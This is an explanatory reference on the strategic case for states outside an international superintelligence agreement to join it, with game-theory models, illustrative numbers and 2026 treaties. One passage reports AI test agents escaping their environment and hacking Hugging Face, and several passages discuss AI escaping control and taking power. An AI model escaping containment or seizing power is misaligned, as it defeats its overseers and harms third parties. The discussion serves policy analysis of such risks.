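# Why a state outside an international AI agreement would join it when a member may build superintelligence first

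## The agreement, the frontrunner inside it and the state outside

An international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) commits its member states to common duties about how they, and the companies on their territory, develop and use the most capable AI systems. The decision to join is unusual when one member is also the frontrunner, the state closest to building superintelligence. A non-member then has to ask what it would gain by accepting these duties alongside a country that may build superintelligence first whatever other states do.

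Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every economically or militarily important domain. No such system exists yet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence, which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The step from one to the other could be short, because AI systems already do part of the engineering that produces their successors. If each generation speeds up work on the next, in software, chip design and chip manufacture, progress keeps accelerating, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy. The disagreement matters to a state outside an agreement because the speed of the process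 determines how much warning that state would get.

The decision to join matters because of two possible outcomes, loss of control and a decisive strategic advantage. Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct or stop a superintelligent system. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with such an advantage could turn international relations from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, into hierarchy. After a loss of control, the AI system itself might be at the top of that hierarchy, and the state that built it would be no better off than the others.

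Analysts disagree about whether superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. The usual argument is that a sufficiently capable system might find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence, and so remove the nuclear deterrent that now protects weaker nuclear powers. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. Fear of such an advantage can still do harm, because a government that expects to lose its deterrent may act early in a crisis.

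The harm from losing control of an AI system would cross borders, wherever its developers worked. A system that its makers cannot stop could copy itself to computers in other countries, including those that stayed out of the project. Economists call this kind of harm a public bad, meaning that no one can opt out of it and that harm to one victim does not reduce the harm to others. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The episode fell far short of loss of control in the sense above, but it did harm a company other than the developer.

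Benefits are easier to keep at home than harms. A company that runs a powerful model on its own servers chooses who may use it, and a government can order it to turn foreigners away. The US already restricts foreign access to hardware. The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported that Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, remains the most advanced that China can buy under licence. The US Commerce Department tightened the limits again on 16 November 2026, and the new rules cover overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Exclusion is rarely complete, because thieves copy software and published discoveries spread. Still, an outside state would suffer its full share of a catastrophe but receive only the gains that the builder shares or fails to protect.

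### What the members could agree to do

Proposals for an agreement fall into three broad kinds, and the prospect that a member builds superintelligence first means something different in each.

Under a halt agreement, members stop work towards superintelligence until they judge it safe. A member could get there first by breaching the agreement, either by working on in secret or by renouncing its duties and resuming openly. The frontrunner is best placed to do this because it keeps its lead in chips, trained models and engineers during the halt. A member could also get there first lawfully, if the halt ends as planned and the state that was closest when work stopped resumes from the same point. For a non-member, the two cases are very different. A breach restarts the race, perhaps without warning and before the safety research is finished. The planned end of a halt removes much of the danger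 of losing control, provided that the members judged safety correctly, but it doesn't settle who receives the benefits or who holds the power. The agreement also needs penalties for outsiders as well as duties for members, since a single developer working outside it could defeat its purpose.

A joint project is an agreement under which members build advanced AI together and ban frontier development elsewhere. If the members build superintelligence first, the agreement has worked as designed. A non-member's worry is then that a group of other states owns the technology, and its main reason to join is the project's promise to share the benefits. Ownership may be lopsided even inside the project, because the frontrunner would bring most of the chips and know-how, and the data centres have to be in some state's territory.

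Some schemes for pooling resources lack the features that define a joint project. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, argues in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that middle powers should combine their research institutions, computing budgets and expertise. A middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight but little prospect of building superintelligence itself. This approach is sometimes called "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory. It would give participants a better claim to help check on everyone else. But the scheme includes neither the frontrunner nor a ban, so an American or Chinese company could still build superintelligence first without breaking its rules.

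The loosest kind of agreement is a club of shared standards, whose members promise to test systems, report accidents and compare methods. A member may build superintelligence first simply because its companies carry on with their business, which would break no promise. The best recent example is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November. The signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models (the most capable ones) and to publishing the non-sensitive results. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to install mechanisms for shutting down their models during training, during internal use and after release. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The declaration lists loss of control among the risks but sets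 no level of capability at which anyone must stop.

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in Paris, but the United States government did not. The word "frontrunner" fits these facts only loosely, because it refers to a state, while companies build the AI. A government can still order a company to go faster after the company has signed.

### Who stands outside

The United States is the frontrunner on most measures at the end of 2026. Computing capacity, the stock of specialised chips used to train and run AI, gives a rough idea of its lead. Miailhe puts the American share of the world total at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at about 5 percent, which would leave about 5 percent for everyone else. He cites no source for these figures and does not explain whether a country's share includes chips that its companies run abroad. The figures are good enough to rank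 these players, but too rough to use in calculations.

A laggard is a state that is behind the frontrunner but could still race. China is the obvious example. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind", and he pointed to the small number of Chinese orders for the H200 while the country builds up its own chip industry. This is weak evidence, because Bessent is an interested party and few orders could equally mean that Beijing trusts its domestic chips to catch up. A state that could race may also choose not to, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. If a laggard does race, it changes the danger for every other country, including the frontrunner.

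Some states could not race to build superintelligence but make something that the frontrunner cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan. Unlike poorer or less specialised countries, such states can slow the frontrunner down by withholding their goods, and can ask for something in return for supplying them.

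Most states have neither a realistic chance in the race nor a product that the frontrunner needs. This group includes Kenya and Moldova, as well as some middle powers, which may have large economies and diplomatic networks but still be unable to alter the pace of development by themselves. The group has no sharp boundary. France has its own developer, Mistral AI, but if the whole European Union holds a twentieth of the world's computing capacity, France seems unlikely to overtake anyone alone.

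### What governments had agreed by November 2026

President Donald Trump signed an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", or SI, in American government usage, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. In official American texts, SI therefore means AI in general. The name of the US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not evidence that the two governments are discussing systems beyond human ability.

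That dialogue dates from the Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September. The two sides agreed to talk regularly about the technology's possible benefits and risks, to hold the next round of talks by November, and to set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. The Tribune's opinion article *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compares the channel to the 1963 hotline, which worked because both superpowers knew what a nuclear incident looked like. There is no shared definition of an AI incident, and neither government has published what would oblige it to use the channel. Shortly before the two leaders met again, VOA (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that the channel was not yet operational.

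Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than an understanding of November 2024 that kept AI from making decisions about nuclear weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI remains under human control. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would contain or when negotiators would write them. Bessent said that the military understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

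Meanwhile, other governments had begun to act without the two leading powers. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Its 22 original signatories came from 20 states and the European Commission. They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. This last request is the closest thing in the diplomatic record to a halt agreement, but it only asks members to explore such an institution. Hindustan Times, in *World leaders call for global oversight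 of frontier AI models* (2026), pointed out that the statement creates no agency, sets no thresholds and does not make testing compulsory.

Pax Silica is a different kind of partnership, meant to keep AI development supplied with chips, minerals and other inputs. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The frontrunner thus leads a group that includes several of its own suppliers. On 15 November 2026 ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, committing to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure and to act together against theft and smuggling. They also plan working groups on subjects that include "pro-innovation" policy, the adoption of AI in key sectors, and security. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings. Helberg, the American official who runs the initiative,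 expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, A News reported. If the Netherlands joined, the partnership would include the country that makes the lithography machines.

| Text | Original signatories | Prominent absentees at signing |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates; European Commission | United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan, South Korea |
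| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone; nine companies | United States, China, Germany, India, South Korea |
| San Francisco Declaration (Pax Silica), 15 November 2026 | Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United States | China, Canada, France, Germany, Netherlands |

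None of these texts or understandings binds any state to limit its work on superintelligence, and joining all of them would give a state no right to stop the frontrunner. The Call is an appeal, the Paris pledges carry no penalty, and the San Francisco Declaration concerns the security of supply. The understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions restricts how armed forces may use AI but does not limit what either country may build.

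Weak agreements sometimes develop into stronger ones. Miailhe recalls that the Vienna Convention of 1985 set no binding limits on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only common definitions and a forum for comparing data, and that the binding Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Researchers published the discovery of the ozone hole seven weeks after the convention. AI also alarmed governments over the summer, and the two leading powers have so far responded with a promise of guardrails and a channel that was still not working in mid-November.

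## When joining is worth more than staying out

A government weighing a stronger agreement than any of these has to compare its future as a member with its future as an outsider. The two may differ in the chance that humans lose control of a superintelligent system, in how the state fares if humans keep control, and in what the state gives up by joining. The participation condition combines these factors in one inequality. The version below and all its numbers are this reference's own illustration. Nobody has measured these quantities, but even invented values show which ones matter most to which kind of state.

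### The participation condition

The chance that humans lose control is p_out if the state stays out and p_in if it joins. Both depend on other states' choices, which the state takes as given. L is the size of the loss if humans lose control. If they keep control, the state gets v_out as an outsider or v_in as a member. The cost of membership, c, includes inspections, abandoned projects and lost trade with non-members.

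These quantities are on a common scale, where 0 is the state's position today and 1 is the value of a full share in the benefits safe superintelligence could bring it. A loss of L = 5 is then five times as large as the gain from a full share.

An outsider gets v_out with probability 1 − p_out and loses L with probability p_out. Staying out therefore has an expected value of

(1 − p_out) × v_out − p_out × L

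The same reasoning gives the expected value of joining, less the cost:

(1 − p_in) × v_in − p_in × L − c

Subtracting the value of staying out from the value of joining, and collecting terms, shows that joining pays if

(p_out − p_in) × (v_out + L) + (1 − p_in) × (v_in − v_out) > c

The risk effect is (p_out − p_in) × (v_out + L). This is the fall in the chance of catastrophe multiplied by what the state would lose in one, which is the direct loss L plus the v_out it would otherwise have enjoyed. The benefit effect is (1 − p_in) × (v_in − v_out). This is the extra benefit a member gets over an outsider, multiplied by the chance that humans keep control, since nobody benefits if they lose it.

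Reducing the future to two outcomes leaves out a lot. Even if humans kept full control of AI, a rival could conquer the state, or a war over the technology could break out. So v_out has to be an average over good and bad outcomes, and it could be negative.

### Four worked cases

In every case below, the chance of losing control is 15 percent if the state stays out. The laggard appears twice because its better choice depends on L.

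| State | p_in | L | v_out | v_in | c | Risk effect | Benefit effect | Sum | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state | 0.15 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.085 | 0.085 | Yes |
| Supplier | 0.13 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.087 | 0.197 | Yes |
| Laggard, severe loss | 0.10 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.28 | −0.09 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Laggard, mild loss | 0.10 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.08 | −0.09 | −0.01 | No |
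| Supplier whose help speeds the frontrunner | 0.17 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.11 | 0.083 | −0.027 | No |

The small state, which might be Kenya or Moldova, has no influence on the pace of development, so its risk effect is zero however large L is. Even a government that greatly fears superintelligence would have no safety reason to join. The state joins only for the benefits, which are worth 0.085 to it and exceed the cost of 0.05. It would stay out if the members offered it less than about 0.56 instead of 0.6.

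A supplier such as the Netherlands can withhold something that the frontrunner needs. If its membership cuts the risk from 15 to 13 percent, the risk effect is 0.02 × 5.5 = 0.11, more than twice the cost of membership. The supplier would therefore join even if members got no more than outsiders. Because so much is at stake, a reduction of just under one percentage point would be enough to offset the cost.

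The laggard gives up more by joining. It might reach the frontier itself, so if humans keep control, it does better outside the agreement (0.6) than inside (0.5). The burden of membership is also twice as large because it has projects to stop. It still joins if L = 5, but stays out if L = 1, and the two options are equal at L = 3.2. Two governments could therefore agree on every probability and choose differently because one thinks loss of control would be much less terrible. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have no concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. Better evidence of the danger could be as effective as a better share of the benefits in persuading this kind of laggard to join.

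In the last row, the supplier joins a joint project and brings its machines and engineers, so the frontrunner reaches superintelligence sooner and with less safety work done. This raises the risk from 15 to 17 percent, and the supplier would do better outside even if membership were free. To persuade it to join at the stated cost, the members would have to raise v_in to about 0.69.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains why speed could have this effect. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half the time to use each generation of AI systems for safety work before a stronger one replaces it. They then reach every later level of capability knowing less than they otherwise would.

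But a faster frontrunner could also be safer. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the government would want to use its lead that way, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

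Whether joining an AI safety agreement reduces the risk depends on how the agreement uses the new member's contribution. Under a halt agreement, a supplier would withhold its machines from anyone who broke the halt, whereas in a joint project it would send them to the laboratory closest to superintelligence. Members of a joint project would need to show that it is careful enough to offset the risk added by its speed.

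### Free riding

Both v_out and p_out depend on what the state does outside the agreement, although the cases treat v_out as a fixed number. p_out varies because an outsider that builds its own superintelligence creates a different danger from one that does nothing. A government should therefore value each option it has outside the agreement, including its drawbacks, and compare joining with the best one.

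The least burdensome option is free riding, which means benefiting from the safety that others provide without taking on the duties of membership. Joining does not make the small state any safer, so its only reason to join is the gap between v_in and v_out, which cheap technology from elsewhere could narrow. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), governments can cheaply obtain Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, and these models perform close to the frontier. If they raised v_out from 0.5 to 0.55, the benefit effect would fall to 0.0425 and the small state would stay out.

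States outside the agreement may not always have cheap access to capable open models. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) puts the best open models roughly half a year behind the frontier, but suggests that misuse could become harmful enough to make even China release less. If both great powers restrict access to their best systems, countries with neither leverage nor good security may be "stuck with yesterday's tools". Free riding is also a poor choice for any state whose own decision changes the risk. The supplier in the second row of the table would save 0.05 by staying out but lose a reduction in danger worth 0.11.

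### Racing

A state that is behind can try to build superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out the case for it as four assumptions: very powerful AI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security depends heavily on who controls it; and someone else is already racing or soon will be. A government that believes all four has a serious reason to distrust any agreement, because if it stops and a rival cheats, it could lose its independence for good, and no later penalty on the rival would restore it.

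They grant all four assumptions and still find racing unwise. They list five routes to catastrophe: an AI system that escapes control and takes power, misuse by whoever commands the system, preventive war, an accumulation of smaller shocks that ends in collapse, and a gradual, voluntary transfer of power to machines. Even a complete technical solution to controlling AI would remove only the first. Societies would have to deal with the rest through laws, diplomacy and new institutions, and a race leaves less time for these.

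They also doubt that the winner of a race would dominate everyone else, because that might require being many steps ahead, and a lead of that size is hard to keep. On a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies generally reach level two or three, which is too low to stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models. A laggard that can steal the frontrunner's work can stay close without racing itself, which makes staying out of the agreement more comfortable.

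Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. If states believe the winner will dominate everyone, winning seems necessary, but the state that is behind also has a reason to attack before the leader finishes.

A laggard also has to compare a guaranteed share with a gamble on winning everything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that the United States and China should each prefer a guarantee of 20 percent of power and resources after superintelligence to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything, because the first fifth of the world's wealth is worth far more to a country than the last. If this is right, the laggard's v_out is lower than its chance of winning suggests, provided that it can rely on the guarantee. But the paper also points out that the winner will have no incentive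 to share power once superintelligence exists.

Racing can also change the risk. Suppose the laggard's own race raises the chance of losing control from 15 to 20 percent while v_out stays at 0.6. With L = 5, the risk effect doubles to 0.56 and joining is clearly better. With L = 1, the sum rises only to 0.07, which is still below the cost of 0.1. Warning a government that a race is dangerous is therefore unlikely to persuade it to join if it thinks the danger is mild.

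### An alliance with the frontrunner

A state that cannot race could attach itself to one that can. Amadori and co-authors, in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), call this strategy the Vassal's Wager: a middle power allies with one superpower and hopes that it wins. For the bet to pay off, four things have to go right. The patron must reach overwhelming AI capabilities before its rivals, keep control of them, and avoid a war with those rivals. Afterwards it must respect its ally's sovereignty, although the ally would have no recourse if it didn't. If each of these had a 70 percent chance and they were independent of one another, all four would come true only about 24 percent of the time. (The 70 percent is another invented number.)

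That calculation makes the wager look worse than it is. A loss of control or a war between great powers could ruin a middle power whether or not it had a patron, so those dangers count against an alliance only if the alliance makes them more likely. The dangers specific to the wager are that the middle power may back the losing side, or that its patron may win and then abuse its power. The analysis also focuses on rapid progress with no international mechanism to prevent dangerous development. Amadori and co-authors offer no detailed forecast for a world in which progress levels off, where a patron would have less power to abuse.

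Some states have gained by aligning with a superpower. Chatham House, a London think tank, points to the United Arab Emirates, the first international partner in Stargate, an American programme of very large data centres. The Emirates gave up hope of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI and heavy investment in infrastructure. They had capital and energy to offer, and Chatham House describes them as a valued partner rather than a vassal. It still calls alignment a bet that one superpower will be willing and able to provide access over the long term, and it advises governments to put the terms in writing, including the conditions under which either side may suspend them.

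Forethought, a research organisation, has published the most developed plan for how American allies could get good terms. It assumes that the United States needs their help to beat China. Under the plan, countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would keep supplying chips and diplomatic support, and in return demand AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. They could host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, or buy large stakes in the AI companies. If the United States refused, they would turn to China, the only other country with frontier AI, and sell it their chips and chipmaking equipment.

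The economic reasoning behind the plan is that AI creates value only when combined with other things, such as factories, manual labour and expert knowledge, most of which are outside the United States. If competition keeps the price of AI low, a large part of the gains could go to countries that build no frontier models of their own. On that view, the value of staying out (v_out) is quite high for an ally with a good industrial base, and an agreement would have to offer a lot for joining to be worth more.

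The plan depends on allies threatening to sell chips to China instead of America. Few would dare to make that threat, and Forethought admits that such sales are far outside what governments now consider. Brookings warns against ever using supply positions to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. It expects that even a modest, cooperative effort by middle powers could lead Washington to attach conditions to chip licences or use security relationships to discourage them.

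The leverage is also temporary. Amadori and co-authors accept that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by cutting off its supplies, but expect the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. A supplier that wants written guarantees should therefore ask for them while the frontrunner still needs its goods.

Without guarantees, a country can lose access to AI models developed abroad, as happened in June 2026. Brookings reports that a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A hospital or ministry abroad that relied on either model would have lost access because of a decision its own government had no part in.

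An alliance may also make the world more dangerous by bringing superintelligence sooner (last row of the table). Forethought lists as a drawback of its own plan that alerting middle powers to superintelligence could have this effect. Giving the frontrunner more chips and data centres would also speed up development. For an ally to be better off with its deal than with an international agreement, the deal's advantages have to outweigh any extra risk.

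Joining an agreement that includes the frontrunner could carry the same risk as allying with it. If members have no say over the frontrunner's programme, they too depend on it to win safely and behave well afterwards. Membership is better than an alliance only if the agreement limits what the frontrunner may do, or if weaker states can bargain inside it as a group.

### Hedging between powers

Many governments would prefer not to choose between the United States and China. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) studies what she calls technological swing states, middle powers with real technical capacity that deal with both countries without tying themselves to either. She argues that a country cannot easily go back once it has adopted one bloc's standards and rebuilt its supply chains around them, so keeping its options open is valuable while the rivalry is unsettled.

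South Korea is her clearest example. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but its security depends on the United States. American export controls in 2022 and 2023 cut those sales and threatened Korean-owned factories in China. Seoul negotiated waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep bringing American equipment into their Chinese plants without applying for a licence each time. This gave the companies time to move investment gradually.

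Singapore hedges more actively, by cooperating with different partners on different tasks. Its strengths are in data centres, cybersecurity and technical standards, and it can change partners in these fields more easily than Korea can move a chip factory. India mostly influences the terms of debate. Tran credits its 2023 presidency of the G20 group of large economies with shifting talks on AI governance towards development and inclusion.

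A state that hedges by waiting keeps the right to join later, when it knows more about the technology and the other members. A single value of v_out does not capture this advantage. For a country that doubts both the danger and the promises, that right could be worth more than anything the agreement now offers.

The strategy's weakness is that the great powers decide how long it remains possible. The US government could revoke Korea's waivers at its discretion, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might. Leicht says balancing works if the great powers treat AI as something to sell, like oil, because a middle power with a good source of income can then buy from both. If they treat it as a weapon and share it only with trusted partners, the middle power has to pick a patron. The hardest case is when the United States restricts access to its best models and China gives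 away slightly weaker ones. A country might then settle for the Chinese models and later discover that it needed the American ones for its security.

It may be getting harder for states to belong to competing AI initiatives. In July 2026 Kazakhstan became a founding member of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and it has also signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration. In August, according to Brookings, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter stating that Pax Silica signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when or whether the department would send it. But its wording is broad enough to cover an independent project among middle powers, or conceivably a safety agreement that Washington disliked.

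Tran's evidence comes from trade, standards and diplomacy in only three countries, and she does not claim that their governments were following a deliberate strategy. None of the three was deciding whether to join a treaty on superintelligence. The case for waiting also depends on the choice still being available later. If one state gained a decisive advantage while another was hedging, nobody would need to bid for the hedging state's support.

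Hedgers could try to build their own alternative. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", with Airbus and CERN as precedents. The partnership would give members more control over the systems they use and more weight in negotiations, but it would be difficult to fund. Brookings thinks a credible joint effort, limited to physical and industrial AI, would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while five American companies expect to invest more than 700 billion in 2026 alone. Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* questions whether national control over AI is realistic for middle powers. A pooled effort of this size might raise v_out, since members would not lose everything if a foreign supplier cut them off. It would have little effect on p_out, because the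 frontrunner would carry on as before.

### Threatening sabotage

A state that stays out could also threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds a proposal around this threat. States would spy on one another's projects and warn rivals that a bid for dominance would bring escalating responses, from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. The paper calls the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

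Sabotage and military strikes are attractive because they require neither the frontrunner's consent nor anyone's trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI developers cannot at present fend off either one from a well-resourced state, and that either would probably stop work at a data centre almost at once. A state that expects permanent subordination would also have a strong motive to attack, since it has little to gain by waiting. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

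But Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt the threat of sabotage. Cyberattacks might not be enough to eliminate a rival's programme. Bombing data centres would mean attacking the United States or China, both nuclear powers, over research that looks harmless from outside. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war for that reason. They also cite several sceptics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argue that mutual sabotage probably won't work.

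Deterrence also needs a line that both sides can recognise. An AI programme improves gradually, and there may be no single event that marks when it becomes intolerable. Amadori and co-authors apply this to middle powers with nuclear arsenals, whose red lines would be unclear and enforceable only by a final, catastrophic act, with no smaller steps before it. A frontrunner might reasonably doubt that anyone would start a nuclear war over one more training run. Secrecy weakens deterrence further, because a state cannot punish progress it doesn't see. A state that does see it is about to lose may attack outright.

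In the participation condition, a successful threat of attack lowers p_out without the state taking on the burdens of membership. But if the threat fails, it could start a war between major powers, which would push v_out far below zero. Only the few states that could carry out such an attack have this option, and even for them its value depends on how the frontrunner would react, which they can only guess.

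The threat would be more believable if the frontrunner had agreed in advance to remain vulnerable. Forethought suggests that allies demand "kill switches" on American data centres, so that they could destroy the machines if Washington cut off their access to AI. The frontrunner would have to accept this while it still needed its allies' chips, and inspectors would have to check that the switches worked. A state could get this protection only by negotiating an agreement with the frontrunner.

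## States that could still race

The participation condition treats other states' choices as fixed. A laggard cannot assume this, because the frontrunner may speed up or slow down in response to the laggard's choices. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only its own.

Whether inspections could be enough to sustain an agreement depends on the kind of game the states are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Inspections alone would not save an agreement there, because they would only show each side that the other was cheating. Something would have to change the payoffs, such as a penalty or a reward. In a trust game, also called a coordination game or a stag hunt, each state prefers to hold back if the other does and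 races only because it fears that the other will, so good inspections might be enough.

### How rivalry erodes caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Later researchers treat this model as the foundation of the field. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

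A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when μ is large, a team gains little by taking more risk.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. An organisation could be in this position if it knows its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. With n teams, each then chooses a safety level of μ / (e × n), or full safety if that figure is above 1. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

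| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge all raise the risk in these cases. A team that knows it is weak takes more chances. If everyone knows everything, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, with a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, e. With a lead of 0.4 and e = 1, the leader accepts a 60 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity cuts this to 20 percent.

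There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. When enmity is low, the race can also be safer if teams know one another's capabilities than if each knows only its own, as the last row shows.

A laggard can raise the risk even if it never wins, because a close competitor pushes the leader to skimp on safety. If the laggard joined an agreement and stopped racing, the leader could be more cautious, provided that the next competitor was further behind. The laggard's membership could therefore reduce the risk in a way that a small state's could not.

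The result about knowledge creates a problem for anyone designing an agreement, because inspectors who reveal how close the competitors are could make them less careful. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

### A laggard and a frontrunner choose whether to pause

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that limit and ask when two self-interested states would both accept a moratorium. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

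Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. Four quantities describe their situation:

- Δ is the capability gap, or how far the frontrunner leads in computing power, research and wealth.
- W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0 it does as well as the winner.
- C is the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It resembles L in the participation condition, but the zero point differs. Here zero is the value of total defeat, whereas there it was the state's position today.
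- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is low, the state with the lead almost always wins, and when it is high, the laggard has a better chance.

The safety level s is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racing winner loses control 15 percent of the time. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The figure is a judgement, because 15 percent does not come directly from the surveys.

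For state i facing state j, the expected payoff is

P(i wins) × [s_i − (1 − s_i) × C] + P(i loses) × [s_j × (1 − W) − (1 − s_j) × C]

The first half covers the cases in which state i wins. State i gets 1 if it keeps control and loses C if it doesn't. The second half covers the cases in which its rival wins. State i then gets 1 − W if the rival keeps control and also loses C if the rival doesn't. Only the winner's safety level matters, because the race stops when someone builds superintelligence.

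If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A state that races against a pausing rival gets a boost equal to 0.15 of capability, which is the safety it gave up. Suppose that Δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1. The possible outcomes are then:

| Choices | Frontrunner wins | Laggard wins | Chance of losing control |
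|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Only the laggard races | 62% | 38% | 5.7% |
| Only the frontrunner races | 97% | 3% | 14.6% |
| Both race | 88% | 12% | 15% |

A state should pause if C is high enough, and how high depends on what the rival does. If the frontrunner pauses and W = 1, the laggard can expect 0.12 from pausing too and 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15C) from racing. The two are equal when C is about 3.6, and above that the laggard should pause.

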